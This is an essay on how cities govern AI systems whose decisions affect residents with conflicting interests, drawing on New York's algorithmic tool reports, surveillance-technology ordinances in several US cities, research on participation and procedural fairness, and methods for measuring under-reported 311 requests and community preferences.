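# Aligning municipal AI systems with residents whose interests conflict

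## What a city's AI systems decide and whose interests they touch

A municipal AI system is software that uses machine learning, optimisation or a language model to make or shape a city's decisions about its residents. Some set the timing of traffic lights, while others rank buildings for inspection, estimate where landlords are harassing tenants, or check licence applicants' documents. Cities made such decisions, and residents quarrelled over them, long before the software existed. But to use software, somebody has to write down the city's priorities in a form a computer can apply, and the software then applies that version to thousands of cases.

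In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what the people it serves want, or would want if they understood the matter well. Researchers usually picture one system with one user, but a city's system serves many residents whose interests can conflict. A green light for traffic on an avenue makes pedestrians wait to cross it, and an inspector sent to one building for the morning can't inspect another at the same time. Aligning a municipal AI system therefore involves choosing between residents.

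### What New York counts

New York is one of the few cities that publish a list of their AI systems, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). Under Local Law 35, agencies report their "algorithmic tools" every year. The latest compilation, the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), covers 2025. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 19 reported a total of 86 tools, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022.

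A tool must meet three criteria to go on the list. It must use machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis. It must make or assist in decisions about policies and their implementation. Those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests, including access to city services.

Agencies interpret these criteria broadly. They reported automatic captions on Zoom, programs the public health laboratory uses to assemble virus genomes, and a single use of Google's Gemini to draw the icon for a noise app. The figure of 86 is therefore a poor guide to how much power over residents the city has given to software. An agency's own total can also understate its involvement. The housing department reported no tools, although it built a tenant-harassment model that another agency uses and reported.

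For 2025 the city also asked agencies how much each tool can do without an employee, and gave them four labels to choose from.

| Label | Who acts | Example from the 2025 list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informative | The employee, who may use or ignore the output | Fire-risk scores for buildings |
| Supervised | The tool, once an employee gives permission | Cameras that pick out loud mufflers |
| Monitored | The tool, unless an employee overrides it | Traffic signals in midtown Manhattan |
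| Fully autonomous | The tool, with no employee involved | Machine translation of the city's website |

The labels describe an employee's formal power over the output, not how often employees use that power or what is at stake for the resident. For example, the police department's facial recognition has the mildest label, while the website translator has the strongest.

### Four kinds of system

An optimiser looks for the setting that makes some quantity, called its objective, as large or as small as possible. One example is Midtown in Motion, which New York's transportation department has run since 2011. Sensors measure how long motor vehicles take to travel through and around an area from First to Ninth Avenue and from 34th to 57th Street. The software sorts the congestion into four levels, from light to heavy, and picks a signal plan to match. The department's stated aim is better flow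 for "all modes of transportation", yet the only input it lists is motor vehicle travel time. Engineers may well have built minimum crossing times into the plans, but a system with only that input cannot respond to a crowd waiting on the kerb.

A ranker puts people or places in order of priority for something scarce. New York's fire department uses one called ALARM (A Learning Approach to Risk Modeling) to schedule inspections among about 330,000 buildings. The city's child-welfare agency ranks open cases for extra review.

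Predictors estimate where or when something will happen and leave the response open. Since October 2025 New York's Public Engagement Unit, which sends staff out to knock on tenants' doors, has worked with the Tenant Harassment Risk Model. It gives a building a score from 0 to 100, calculated from housing violations, eviction filings, the building's finances and complaints to 311, the city's non-emergency line. The unit receives scores only for buildings with at least 11 flats, at least half of them rent-regulated. A tenant in a six-flat building will not get a visit by this route, whatever the landlord does. (The border between predicting and ranking is thin. Any list of predictions becomes a ranking once staff start at the top.)

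Cities use language models as assistants, which answer questions, and more recently as agents, which carry out a series of steps. New York's MyCity chatbot, for example, was an assistant for business owners. Futian, a district of Shenzhen in southern China, introduced agents at community service points on 6 March 2026. When someone applies to change a hygiene licence for public premises, an agent downloads the seven required documents, checks them and gives staff a report with a recommended conclusion (Wei, 2026, *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0*). This used to take staff up to a working day, and the agent does it in minutes.

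The Futian agents also sort residents' complaints. This probably affects more people, because the way a district groups complaints influences what it treats as a problem. Employees used to spend up to a month categorising requests and tracing causes, and China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that a single command now sorts them and produces suggested improvements. Li Xiaoming, a district official, told the newspaper that the main purpose was to reduce the workload of front-line staff. These accounts of speed come from the district and its contractor, and neither Wei nor China Daily gives an error rate. Each department must assign an employee to oversee the system, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026).

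Under New York's labels, the licence check would count as informative, because the agent acts on the documents but an official still decides on the licence. Raleigh, North Carolina, has gone further, though so far only with its own employees. Andrews (2026) reports in *Raleigh moves AI agents into city services* that the city's agents have been in production since May 2026 and resolve nearly half of staff requests for IT support with no human involved. The city plans to offer them to residents next. Residents may also use their own agents. The Burnes Center's *AI agents are coming for government*, an article about Boston, raises the concern that outside agents could reserve scarce services. An appointment might then go to whoever has the better software.

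### From a fire to an inspection list

ALARM is a good system for following one decision from start to finish, because the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation describes the system's parts in some detail.

A municipal AI system starts with a public problem. For example, people die in building fires, and fire crews cannot inspect every building at once. A city that treats this as a question of which buildings to inspect first has already made a choice, because it could spend the same money on smoke alarms.

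Next the department needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that a city uses in place of what it cares about. New York's Civic Engagement Commission is unusually open about one of its proxies. It sends interpreters to polling places and would like to know how many registered voters speak limited English, but no reliable figures exist for all the languages it serves. So it uses census estimates of voting-age citizens who speak limited English, which it calls a "proxy measure of need". The fire department's proxies are less visible. Its model draws on dispatch records, building characteristics, census data, civilian injuries, nearby felony crimes and calls to 311. Not everyone calls 311, as the city's health department notes about food poisoning, so two equally dangerous buildings can look different in the data. The choice of which harms to record also matters, because a fire that drives thirty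 families from their homes but hurts nobody counts as a fire without adding to the tally of deaths and injuries.

Then comes the objective. One part of ALARM estimates the probability that a fire will start in a building, and the department refits it every month on five years of incidents. A second part estimates how likely a fire there is to injure or kill a civilian. Somebody had to decide how to combine the two. Suppose building A has a 4 per cent chance of fire in a year, and 1 per cent of such fires hurt someone, while building B has a 1 per cent chance of fire and 4 per cent of its fires hurt someone. Multiplying gives both the same expected harm:

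0.04 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004

A department that multiplies will treat A and B alike, while one that is especially worried about deadly fires will give severity more weight and send its crew to B. The city's entry for ALARM omits the formula, so residents cannot tell from it which approach the department took.

The output is a score from one, the highest risk, to nine. Among buildings with the same score, those with more residents come first. This protects more people per visit, but someone in a small house waits behind the tenants of a tower that is no more dangerous. The rule is defensible, but it is an ethical position about numbers of people, which fire data cannot establish.

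ALARM's scores are advisory, so the officers who schedule inspections may depart from them, but there are so many buildings that they could hardly do this often without re-ranking them by hand. Their superiors decide how many inspections to pay for, and so how far down the list the crews get. An early inspection is good for most tenants, though their landlord may face a repair bill. Someone renting an illegal basement apartment could lose her home.

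### Preferences, interests and rights

That basement tenant shows why "what residents want" is too vague a goal. A preference is what a resident says or shows they want among the options offered, and she probably wants the inspector to stay away. An interest is whatever would make her life go better or worse, whether or not she has expressed it. She has an interest in not dying in a fire and another in having somewhere to live, and the same inspection may serve the first and harm the second.

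A right is a claim that the city must honour even when setting it aside would do somewhat more good overall. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant had refused to let a housing inspector into the premises where he lived. The United States Supreme Court held that he could insist on a warrant, even though the inspection might have benefited him or his neighbours.

In software, preferences and interests can go into an objective, each with a weight that sets how much it counts against the others. A right fits better as a constraint, a limit the system may not cross however much the objective would gain. The interpreter programme has a rule that works this way. The commission divides polling places among languages in proportion to estimated need, but every eligible language gets at least one, even where strict proportion would give it none.

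### Many residents, one system

Residents have less recourse against a city's AI systems than a chatbot user has against a bad answer. The chatbot user can rephrase the question, change the settings or cancel the subscription. Tenants did not ask for their building to have a harassment score, and most would not know that it has one. Leaving means moving house, which poorer residents are least able to afford.

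Residents also disagree with one another, and discussion does not always resolve their disagreements. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes studies in which Montréal residents rated images of the same streets. They agreed more about some visible qualities than about social ones, such as whether a street felt inclusive. Structured discussion brought them closer on some criteria but not on others. The groups were small, with 12 people in one study and 28 in another, so they cannot show how divided Montréal as a whole is. Mushkani also tuned an image generator on local preferences and asked residents to compare its pictures with those of the untuned version. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the tuned model, 300 favoured the original, and 1,100, just over half, were neutral.

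Even a resident with a clear opinion is several steps removed from the system's code. The council passes laws and budgets, an agency decides what the system is for, and a vendor often builds it. The engineering firm KLD developed and still maintains the software that picks midtown's signal plans. The vendor of the muffler cameras owns their training data. A pedestrian who objects to a signal plan may have to persuade a council member, who has to persuade the agency, which has to instruct the firm.

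People who cannot leave and will not all get their way need a reason to accept decisions that go against them. A decision is legitimate if it gives them reason to accept it as rightly made. Political scientists usually trace legitimacy to three sources. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which depends on who had a say, from output legitimacy, which depends on how good the results are. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how fair the procedure between input and output is.

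New York's list has examples of each. The city's schools rate teachers partly on classroom observations, and teachers had a say, through their union's collective bargaining, in how much each part of the observation counts. Pedestrians have no comparable way to bargain. The muffler cameras are an example of procedure, because staff review the recording before the city issues a summons. ALARM's claim to acceptance rests mostly on results, meaning whether fewer people die in fires and who those people are.

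A system's strength in one respect does not make up for its weakness in another. For example, a signal plan could shorten journeys across midtown, but a pedestrian who now waits longer would have no reason to accept it if nobody measured her waiting time or asked her about the plan.

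## Who can approve, change or refuse a system

Residents' influence over a municipal AI system depends on when they get a say as well as on whether they get one. Before midtown Manhattan's traffic signal system started in 2011, the transportation department had to choose a problem to solve, software to solve it and a measurement to feed into the software. Each choice made the previous one harder to reopen. A pedestrian who objects to the signal plans today is doing so about fifteen years after those choices were made.

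### Six chances to change a system

The table lists six decisions in the life of a system and one possible decision-maker for each. In practice, agency staff often make most of these decisions, and the council may vote only on the contract.

| Decision | What is still open | Who could make it, and why | The drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defining the problem | Whether to use software at all | The council, which can spend the money on something else | It usually sees only the agency's proposal |
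| Buying | The vendor, who owns the data, how the city can leave | The council, after a standing commission has read the contract | Staff may already have settled on a vendor |
| Setting the objective | What counts as success, and for whom | Residents chosen by lot, who resemble the city and have time to study the trade-offs | Nobody can vote them out |
| Piloting | Where to try it, and what result would end the trial | The agency head, who can stop it the same day | The agency usually wants the system |
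| Launching | Whether the results justify citywide use | A standing commission, whose members remember what the agency promised | It relies on the agency's figures |
| Renewing the contract | Whether to keep, replace or drop the system | Affected users, who have lived with its errors | People it has quietly helped are unlikely to turn up |

San Diego's street lights show how much the first decision about a system can settle. In 2016 the council approved a $30.3 million upgrade, according to the Times of San Diego. The city presented it mainly as a way to save energy, and the council voted on it as a lighting project. But many of the new lights carried cameras, and residents started to argue about surveillance only after the police began to use the footage.

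Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed employees in seven cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that cities often acquire AI outside the normal buying process, for example through free trials. A council that reviews only large contracts will miss these systems.

Contract renewal leaves a council little time to reconsider a system. In March 2026 Berkeley's council took no action on a package that included a contract with Flock Safety, whose cameras read the number plates of passing cars. The existing contract was due to expire in July, so the council added a special meeting on 7 May. For that meeting the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) drafted a memo on flaws in the purchase, dependence on the vendor and competing products. The board had already raised the combined effect of the city's surveillance tools in its *Police Accountability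 Board Recommendations to Council* (2026). The Berkeley City Council (2026) set aside a generous three hours for public comment, but the board's concerns belonged at the buying stage, and the council now had about two months to find a replacement.

Agency heads can act much faster. In August 2026 the police chief of New Bedford, Massachusetts, suspended the city's Flock cameras after an officer was accused of using them to track a former partner (Barnes, 2026, *New Bedford City Council wants Flock cameras taken down*). But a chief can usually reverse such a suspension. The council passed a temporary ban, but the mayor vetoed it and proposed his own rules (Bianchi, 2026, *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance*).

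Agency staff can also disagree about goals. In *Data and Technology for Equitable Public Administration*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 employees from ten departments of one large American city. They found that employees defined equity differently and that nobody had clear responsibility for achieving it. If such a city leaves a system's objective to its staff, the objective may depend on which department is in charge.

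Affected users bring knowledge that none of these people have. Amsterdam's Participation Council represents people who receive benefits. A similar council for fire inspections would be harder to assemble, because tenants, landlords and the woman in the illegal basement flat are all affected users and want different things.

### Being informed, being consulted and deciding

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban-renewal policy, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969 because officials were using the word "participation" for almost anything. Her ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are ways of managing residents while appearing to involve them. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein called these tokenism because residents learn about a plan, comment on it or sit on an advisory committee, while officials keep the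 right to decide. Residents share the decision or make it only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

New York informs residents by publishing a list of its tools, and a public hearing lets the city consult them. The city's teachers have more power, at the level of partnership, because their union bargains over classroom observations.

The ladder of participation measures how much power officials hand over, but not who receives it. A neighbourhood association with complete control of a camera policy would rank at the top, even if ten homeowners ran it and the tenants next door had never heard of it. A higher rung is better only if the people who hold the power can fairly speak for the rest.

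Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. They found that most participatory AI projects consulted people about particular features, and few let them decide what the system was for or whether to build it. The goal and funding are normally settled before residents see a prototype.

It is also unclear how much earlier involvement would help. In *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) favour participation but concede there is limited evidence that it leads to responsible AI. They also warn of "pseudo-participation", in which an agency borrows the methods without giving anyone influence. Among other things, they suggest writing participation into vendors' contracts. Amsterdam has been testing a procurement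 strategy under which vendors must show how they will involve residents throughout a project. This at least starts the discussion before the purchase, but it puts a company with a financial interest in the sale in charge of consulting residents.

### How a surveillance-technology ordinance works

Some American cities have given residents a formal place in the process by passing surveillance-technology ordinances, which require departments to get permission before they use tools such as plate readers. The American Civil Liberties Union campaigned for these laws, and at least 20 jurisdictions had one by 2021, as Saxena and colleagues note. In San Diego, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026) publishes a guide to the procedure for city departments. It runs roughly as follows:

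1. Staff hold community meetings where they plan to use the technology.
2. The department writes an impact report on what the technology does and whom it could harm. It also writes a use policy, which says who may use the tool, for what purpose, and what happens to the data.
3. The advisory board reviews both documents in public and makes a recommendation.
4. The council votes, and may disregard the recommendation.
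5. If the council approves, the department reports every year on how it has used the technology.

Wray (2022), in *San Diego’s surveillance tech ordinance receives approval*, describes these requirements as applying to existing technologies as well as new ones.

Oakland's procedure is similar. Its Privacy Advisory Commission has nine seats: one for each of the seven council districts, one at large and one for the mayor. The commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists two as vacant. To recommend a technology, members must find that its benefits to the community outweigh its costs and that civil liberties and civil rights are safe. They made that finding about a police tool in April 2026, after asking how much data it generated, how often officers used it and who authorised them. The commission's minutes (2026) record that police also agreed to add a statement that they had found no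 violations of the city's surveillance policy.

The use policy still matters after approval, because departments find new uses for equipment they already have. Oakland's public works department has cameras to catch people dumping rubbish, and under its policy, police requests for the footage go before the city's Privacy Advisory Commission. The commission accepted a report on such requests in June 2026 without discussion, according to its draft minutes (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026). The requests may have been unremarkable, or the five volunteer members may have had little to say about them.

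These laws cover surveillance, but whether a system surveils residents is a poor guide to how much power it has over them. Software that prioritises inspections or times traffic signals can affect far more people than a camera without a privacy commission ever reviewing it.

### What the commissions have changed

Oakland's commission is an example of placation on Arnstein's ladder, since the council can overrule it. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a new contract with Flock, over concerns about who would get the data and whether the company could protect it (Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025)). When the contract reached a council committee in November, more than 100 people signed up to speak, most of them against it. The committee split 2–2, so the contract did not advance (Oakland North's *Under pressure from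 residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025)). In December the full council approved it anyway, by 7–1, for two years and $2 million (Hoodline's *Oakland City Council Approves $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025)).

The opponents got some of what they wanted. According to the news aggregator Particle News, the council added conditions including a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, quarterly independent audits, and a new call for bids within 18 months. These closely match the commission's objections, so it probably had some influence, though the speakers may have had more. Oakland's commission has had more success with general bans. In 2019, the council prohibited the city from using facial recognition, with the commission's support.

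San Diego's 2022 ordinance gave city departments one year to get their existing technologies approved. The departments identified hundreds that needed review, but none reached the council in that year, according to KPBS (2023). The council extended the grace period to four years, according to a later amendment by the City of San Diego. By early 2024 one technology, a police network of cameras and plate readers, had completed the process, which took eight months (The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024)). At that rate, reviewing the city's roughly 300 technologies one at a time would take about 200 years.

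The law itself caused some of this, because its first definition of surveillance was so broad that it included internet search engines. But the mayor, who had criticised the ordinance, also left seats on the board empty. KPBS (2024) found that the mayor's office had received 12 applications in a year, interviewed three candidates in six months and sent none to the council so far that year. A spokesperson blamed the demanding qualifications for each seat. According to Courthouse News, the council shortened the queue by exempting some items from review, including security cameras at public facilities and city staff who serve on federal task forces.

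The board was still catching up as the September 2026 deadline approached. In April it was deciding how to group 54 police technologies into reports (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026)). In July it went through a list of 24 more that remained, across about 11 departments (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026)). Volunteers probably could not examine so many use policies closely in that time.

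Boston has had a surveillance ordinance since 2021, but the police department's own surveillance report for 2025 showed that it had repeatedly monitored social media without the council's approval (Miller, 2026, *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech*). During a trial, Flock had also mistakenly opened Boston's licence plate data to police across the country. The department ended that trial and began others with Motorola and Axon. The annual report worked as intended, but councillors learned of the breach only after the harm was done.

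Nearly all of Boston's councillors have signed an amended ordinance that would require police to report emergency deployments within 30 days, disclose where their plate readers are, and stop using any tool the council rejects. Fatema Ahmad of the Muslim Justice League called it "really embarrassing" that the city needed to spell out the last requirement. The council does have one power that police cannot easily ignore, which is its vote on funding. In November 2026 police officials asked it to approve a $13 million federal grant (Miller, 2026, *Councilors, community activists grill police, city on surveillance technology*). The grant would pay for emergency management as well as surveillance, so refusing it would mean losing money for both.

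Other cities still want such laws. The city council in Quincy, just south of Boston, gave itself more oversight of surveillance technology in November 2026 after residents raised concerns about license plate readers (Boston 25 News' *Quincy approves new rules for surveillance cameras, license plate readers* (2026)).

### Bans in Somerville and a pause in Portland

Two recent proposals cover AI more generally. Cortez (2026) reports in *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use* that councillors in Somerville, Massachusetts, introduced a draft ordinance in November 2026 that would ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions. Banning whole categories means the council doesn't have to judge each product, but it also rules out good ones.

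Portland, Oregon, is considering a pause of about a year on new AI tools. The city already reviews each tool, with more scrutiny for riskier ones, but Council President Jamie Dunphy doubts that its bureaus apply the rules consistently. *Portland police are banned from using AI* (Kaye, 2026) gives one reason for doubt. In April 2026 the city approved Microsoft's Copilot assistant for its staff but excluded the police. Kaye obtained records of at least eight meetings between May and September at which police and city technology staff planned to introduce Copilot to the police, perhaps for more than 1,000 users. A police spokesman said the project was in a discovery phase. Planning to use a tool is different from using it, and staff must be free to propose changing a rule, but these staff had already discussed who would pay for the first year while the public had heard only that police could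 not have the tool.

Portland's proposed one-year moratorium on AI software would exempt low-risk tools such as email sorting, and the city could renew existing AI pilots only if the council granted an exemption (OPB's *Portland considers yearlong moratorium on AI software* (2026)). Police could continue a pilot that searches suspects' devices for child sexual abuse material but could not extend it to other crimes such as retail theft, Dunphy told reporters (Focal News' *Portland City Council to Weigh Year-Long Moratorium on New AI Tools* (2026)). The year is meant to give a new data and privacy office time to write a framework. That office still has no director, and San Diego's one-year deadline became a four-year one.

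The council discussed the moratorium ordinance for about 55 minutes on 2 December. The agenda in Windowbox's *Portland City Council AM Session transcript, Dec 02, 2026* (2026) links to three ordinances passed that morning. The moratorium is not among them and remains a proposal.

### Do people accept a fair decision that goes against them?

Supporters of participation often expect residents to accept a loss more readily if they had a fair hearing. Experiments partly support this. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) had an experimenter set targets for 179 students about to do a task. Some students could comment before hearing their target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards, when their comments could change nothing, still thought it fairer than those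 who could not comment. This is a problem for anyone who judges a consultation by residents' satisfaction, because an agency could raise satisfaction somewhat by holding hearings after it had signed the contract.

The effect can also be large in real decisions. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) reports an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing development projects. The experiment randomly assigned villages to choose through meetings of representatives or by direct vote. The two methods led to broadly similar projects, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied and more willing to contribute.

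Getting the outcome they want matters more to people when they have something to lose. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) ran many experiments for *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, using both invented scenarios and real decisions. Fair procedures helped, but whether people got the outcome they wanted was by far the strongest influence on whether they accepted a decision. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) found something similar for software in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Participants in their online experiment rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was stronger than that of being told the algorithm was biased against particular groups.

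These results are compatible because Olken's villages ended up with similar projects either way, so the procedure itself could affect acceptance, whereas a dispute over plate readers has clear winners and losers. A city should expect a fair procedure to reduce opposition but not end it. Acceptance is only a rough guide to legitimacy, because people can be content with a sham hearing.

### Isn't an elected council enough?

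A sceptic could say that elections already give cities a fair procedure. Oakland's voters chose the council that approved Flock by 7–1, and they can remove its members, whereas the commissioners who voted 4–2 against it were not elected. The hundred or so people who signed up to speak were hardly a representative sample of a city of more than 400,000, since most residents cannot spend an evening waiting to speak.

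This is a good argument for letting the council make the final decision, but a much weaker one for excluding everyone else, because a vote can only lend legitimacy to what the council actually decided. San Diego's councillors approved street lights, and Boston's never approved the social media monitoring. Few councillors anywhere will have voted on how a fire-risk model weighs deaths against the chance of a fire. Elections also give residents little control over such questions, because a voter who likes a councillor's housing policy cannot vote separately on signal timing. Some of the people with most at stake cannot vote for the council at all. In most American cities, that includes immigrants who are not citizens, who have good reason to care who receives a city's license plate data.

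A council can decide in advance which changes to a system must come back to it, such as a new purpose, data source or objective, and have a commission read the details first. Portland's proposal would treat the police pilot in roughly this way, letting officers keep using the tool only for its original purpose.

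## Finding out what residents want and who is not heard

A council or commission reviewing an AI system has to find out what the rest of the city wants from it. Every method of asking reaches some residents more easily than others. The people a method misses are rarely a random selection, so a bigger sample gathered the same way will usually miss them again.

| Method | What it records | Who tends to be missing | How the gap can show |
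| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | Answers to questions the city chose | People who ignore surveys or don't read the language | Replies don't match the census on age, income or housing |
| 311 requests | Problems somebody noticed and reported | People who doubt that the city will respond | Few repeat reports of the same problem |
| Observed behaviour | What people did with the options they had | People who gave up or stayed away | Often only when conditions change and new users appear |
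| Public meeting | The arguments of those who came | Shift workers, parents of small children, the mildly affected | Speakers' addresses cluster in a few districts |
| Residents chosen by lot | Views after study and discussion | People who decline the invitation | Some groups accept far less often than others |
| Polis (online voting on statements) | Votes on what other participants wrote | People who are offline or never see the link | Participants' postcodes don't match the city's |
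| Language model's summary | The main points of written comments | People with unusual views, and all who wrote nothing | Commenters can't find their own view in the summary |
| Simulated residents | A model's guess at what people would say | Any group the model imitates badly | Real residents give different answers |

Observed behaviour is especially easy to misread because sensor data look complete. *Street review* (Mushkani and Koseki, 2025) quotes a Montréal resident whose mother uses a wheelchair: "Even a small flight of stairs means we have to turn around." A pedestrian counter at the top of those stairs would record no wheelchairs, so software that considered only recorded demand would assign no value to a ramp.

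Self-selection persists even when residents are invited by lot, because the people invited still decide whether to give up several weekends. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that citizens' assemblies take a lot of time and that well-resourced groups can be over-represented. Organisers can pick the final panel to match the city on age or income. This helps, but the panel still includes only people who were willing to come, so a night-shift worker on it may not represent those who declined.

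### Measuring under-reporting in 311 requests

If a neighbourhood reports few fallen trees, it may have few fallen trees or few people who call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to tell the difference using repeat reports of the same incident. The first report establishes that the incident exists. The researchers then count how many more reports arrive before an inspector or a crew deals with it, or before a set period ends. If residents report independently and at a steady rate, then:

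reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ days observed

average delay before the first report = 1 ÷ reporting rate

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have ten fallen trees on the city's list, and each tree waits five days for an inspector after the first report. Those waits add up to 50 days of observation in each neighbourhood. Residents of the first send 25 repeat reports, or 0.5 per tree per day, so a tree there typically lies for two days before anyone reports it. Residents of the second send 10, or 0.2 per tree per day, which implies a typical delay of five days, even though the two neighbourhoods would look identical on a map of reported trees.

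Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version of this method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. It allowed for the type of problem, the tree's condition and the risk it posed. They estimated these average delays before the first report:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
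| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The gap is wider between smaller areas. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported similar incidents at about three times the rate of residents in Queens. Rates were higher in areas that were denser, richer, whiter and had more graduates, and the differences by income, race and education remained after accounting for density. The ratios are probably more reliable than the numbers of days, because the estimates required assuming that about two-thirds of incidents would attract no repeat reports.

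The city's own delays in inspection and repair add to the delays in reporting. Counting both, the city resolved the most dangerous tree incidents within about 2 days of their occurrence in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens. Residents of the Bronx reported such incidents quickly but then waited a long time for the city, so more crews would help them more than a campaign to encourage 311 calls. The parks department, where Bhandaram works, was considering several remedies, including ranking incidents by when they probably happened instead of when someone reported them.

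The method needs problems that several people can witness independently, so it works poorly for bed bugs in a flat or food poisoning. It probably couldn't correct the 311 complaints used in New York's tenant-harassment scores either, since often only the tenant knows about the harassment.

### What reweighting a survey can and cannot repair

A survey has a similar problem, but the city at least knows how many people it asked. (Boston's survey of families about school hours, for instance, drew an uneven response.) The usual repair is to give more weight to groups that replied too rarely:

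weight = group's share of the city ÷ group's share of the replies

In a hypothetical city, 60 per cent of adults are tenants and 40 per cent are homeowners. The city asks residents whether inspectors should visit rented buildings without waiting for a complaint. Of the 500 replies, only 150 come from tenants.

| Group | Share of city | Replies | In favour | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
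| Tenants | 60% | 150 | 105 (70%) | 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 |
| Homeowners | 40% | 350 | 105 (30%) | 0.4 ÷ 0.7 = 0.57 |

Without weighting, 210 of the 500 replies, or 42 per cent, are in favour. Weighting raises support to 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 per cent, a majority. It also reduces precision, so 500 replies with these weights are about as informative as 350 from a balanced sample.

But weighting assumes that the tenants who replied resemble those who didn't. Suppose one tenant in ten replied, and only 40 per cent of the rest are in favour because many of them live in illegal flats and fear inspectors. True support among tenants is then 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 40 = 43 per cent, and support in the whole city is about 38 per cent. The weighted survey is further from the truth than the raw one. The city could not discover this from the 500 replies and would have to find some of the people who had not answered.

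Weighting also cannot represent a group from which nobody replied, because there are no answers to weight. If two people replied from a group of thousands, weighting treats their answers as those of the whole group. It cannot fix a badly chosen question either. For example, a yes-or-no form gives a tenant no way to say that they would welcome inspections if the city also guaranteed rehousing.

### Street Review in Montréal

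Small studies that begin with open questions can find such conditions. Mushkani and Koseki contacted more than 100 community organisations and interviewed 28 Montréal residents about what makes a street welcoming. They prioritised groups that planners often overlook. The interviewees gave over 600 descriptors (Mushkani, 2026, *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*), which the researchers condensed into four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity.

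Twelve of the interviewees then scored 120 photographs of 20 streets from 1 to 4, first alone and then in three small groups that discussed the images and agreed on shared scores. Mushkani reports that agreement rose on all four criteria after the discussion. The rise is hard to interpret, because people may have persuaded one another or may have given way towards the end of a three-hour session. In another exercise, 17 people ranked seven street images and hardly agreed about which were "inclusive" or "practical".

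Some of the disagreement clearly had reasons behind it. For example, police on a street reassured some participants and made others feel excluded. Older men, young women and people with impaired mobility tended to give lower inclusivity scores than young men and LGBTQ2+ participants did.

The researchers averaged the scores within each of six demographic groups and trained a model to predict each group's scores from a photograph. On test images, the predictions accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.89). They then ran the model on about 45,000 images from across the city and drew maps, including one of how inclusive the streets would seem to people with impaired mobility.

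This accuracy figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The 15,000 images in the training set came from only 60 spots, because the researchers took 250 frames at each spot and gave them all the same scores. They held back nine spots (15 per cent) for the test, and the scores treated as correct for those nine came from the same 12 people. The model can therefore imitate those 12 people on similar Montréal streets, but nobody knows how well it would predict anyone else's scores. Only two of the 28 interviewees had impaired mobility, so the citywide map for that group is based on two people at most.

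Inclusivity also seems to mean something slightly different in the model's predictions than in the participants' scores. In the participants' scores, it was about equally correlated with accessibility (0.55) and aesthetics (0.54). In the model's predictions, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.64, so the model might overrate the inclusivity of an attractive street that has no ramps. Outlying neighbourhoods scored lower on the maps, but they also had more of the dark and blurred photographs.

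### When half the answers are neutral

Mushkani's second project, on the image generator, involved 30 community organisations over two years. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which became six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. Eighteen people compared pairs of generated street scenes, and the researchers used 35,510 of these comparisons to tune the generator. Only 25 residents compared the tuned generator with the untuned version, and 52.4 per cent of their 2,100 comparisons were neutral.

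A city could report that residents chose the tuned generator 70 per cent of the time when they had a preference, or that they chose it in only 33 per cent of all answers. The figures differ because about half the answers were neutral. Mushkani puts the neutral share between 50.2 and 54.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That range is too narrow as a guide to Montréal, because the calculation treats the answers as independent when the same 25 people gave about 84 each.

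Neutral answers can have several causes, which call for different responses. If two pictures look much alike, the city can use either. If a picture cannot show what the question asks about, such as whether newcomers feel they belong, residents need to visit the street or talk to people who use it. If each picture is better in some way, there is a trade-off that somebody has to decide openly. Residents may also answer neutrally because they are tired. Mushkani found that neutral answers were more common when pictures were similar or of poor quality, but they remained common for inclusivity and diversity even when the pictures were clear and distinct.

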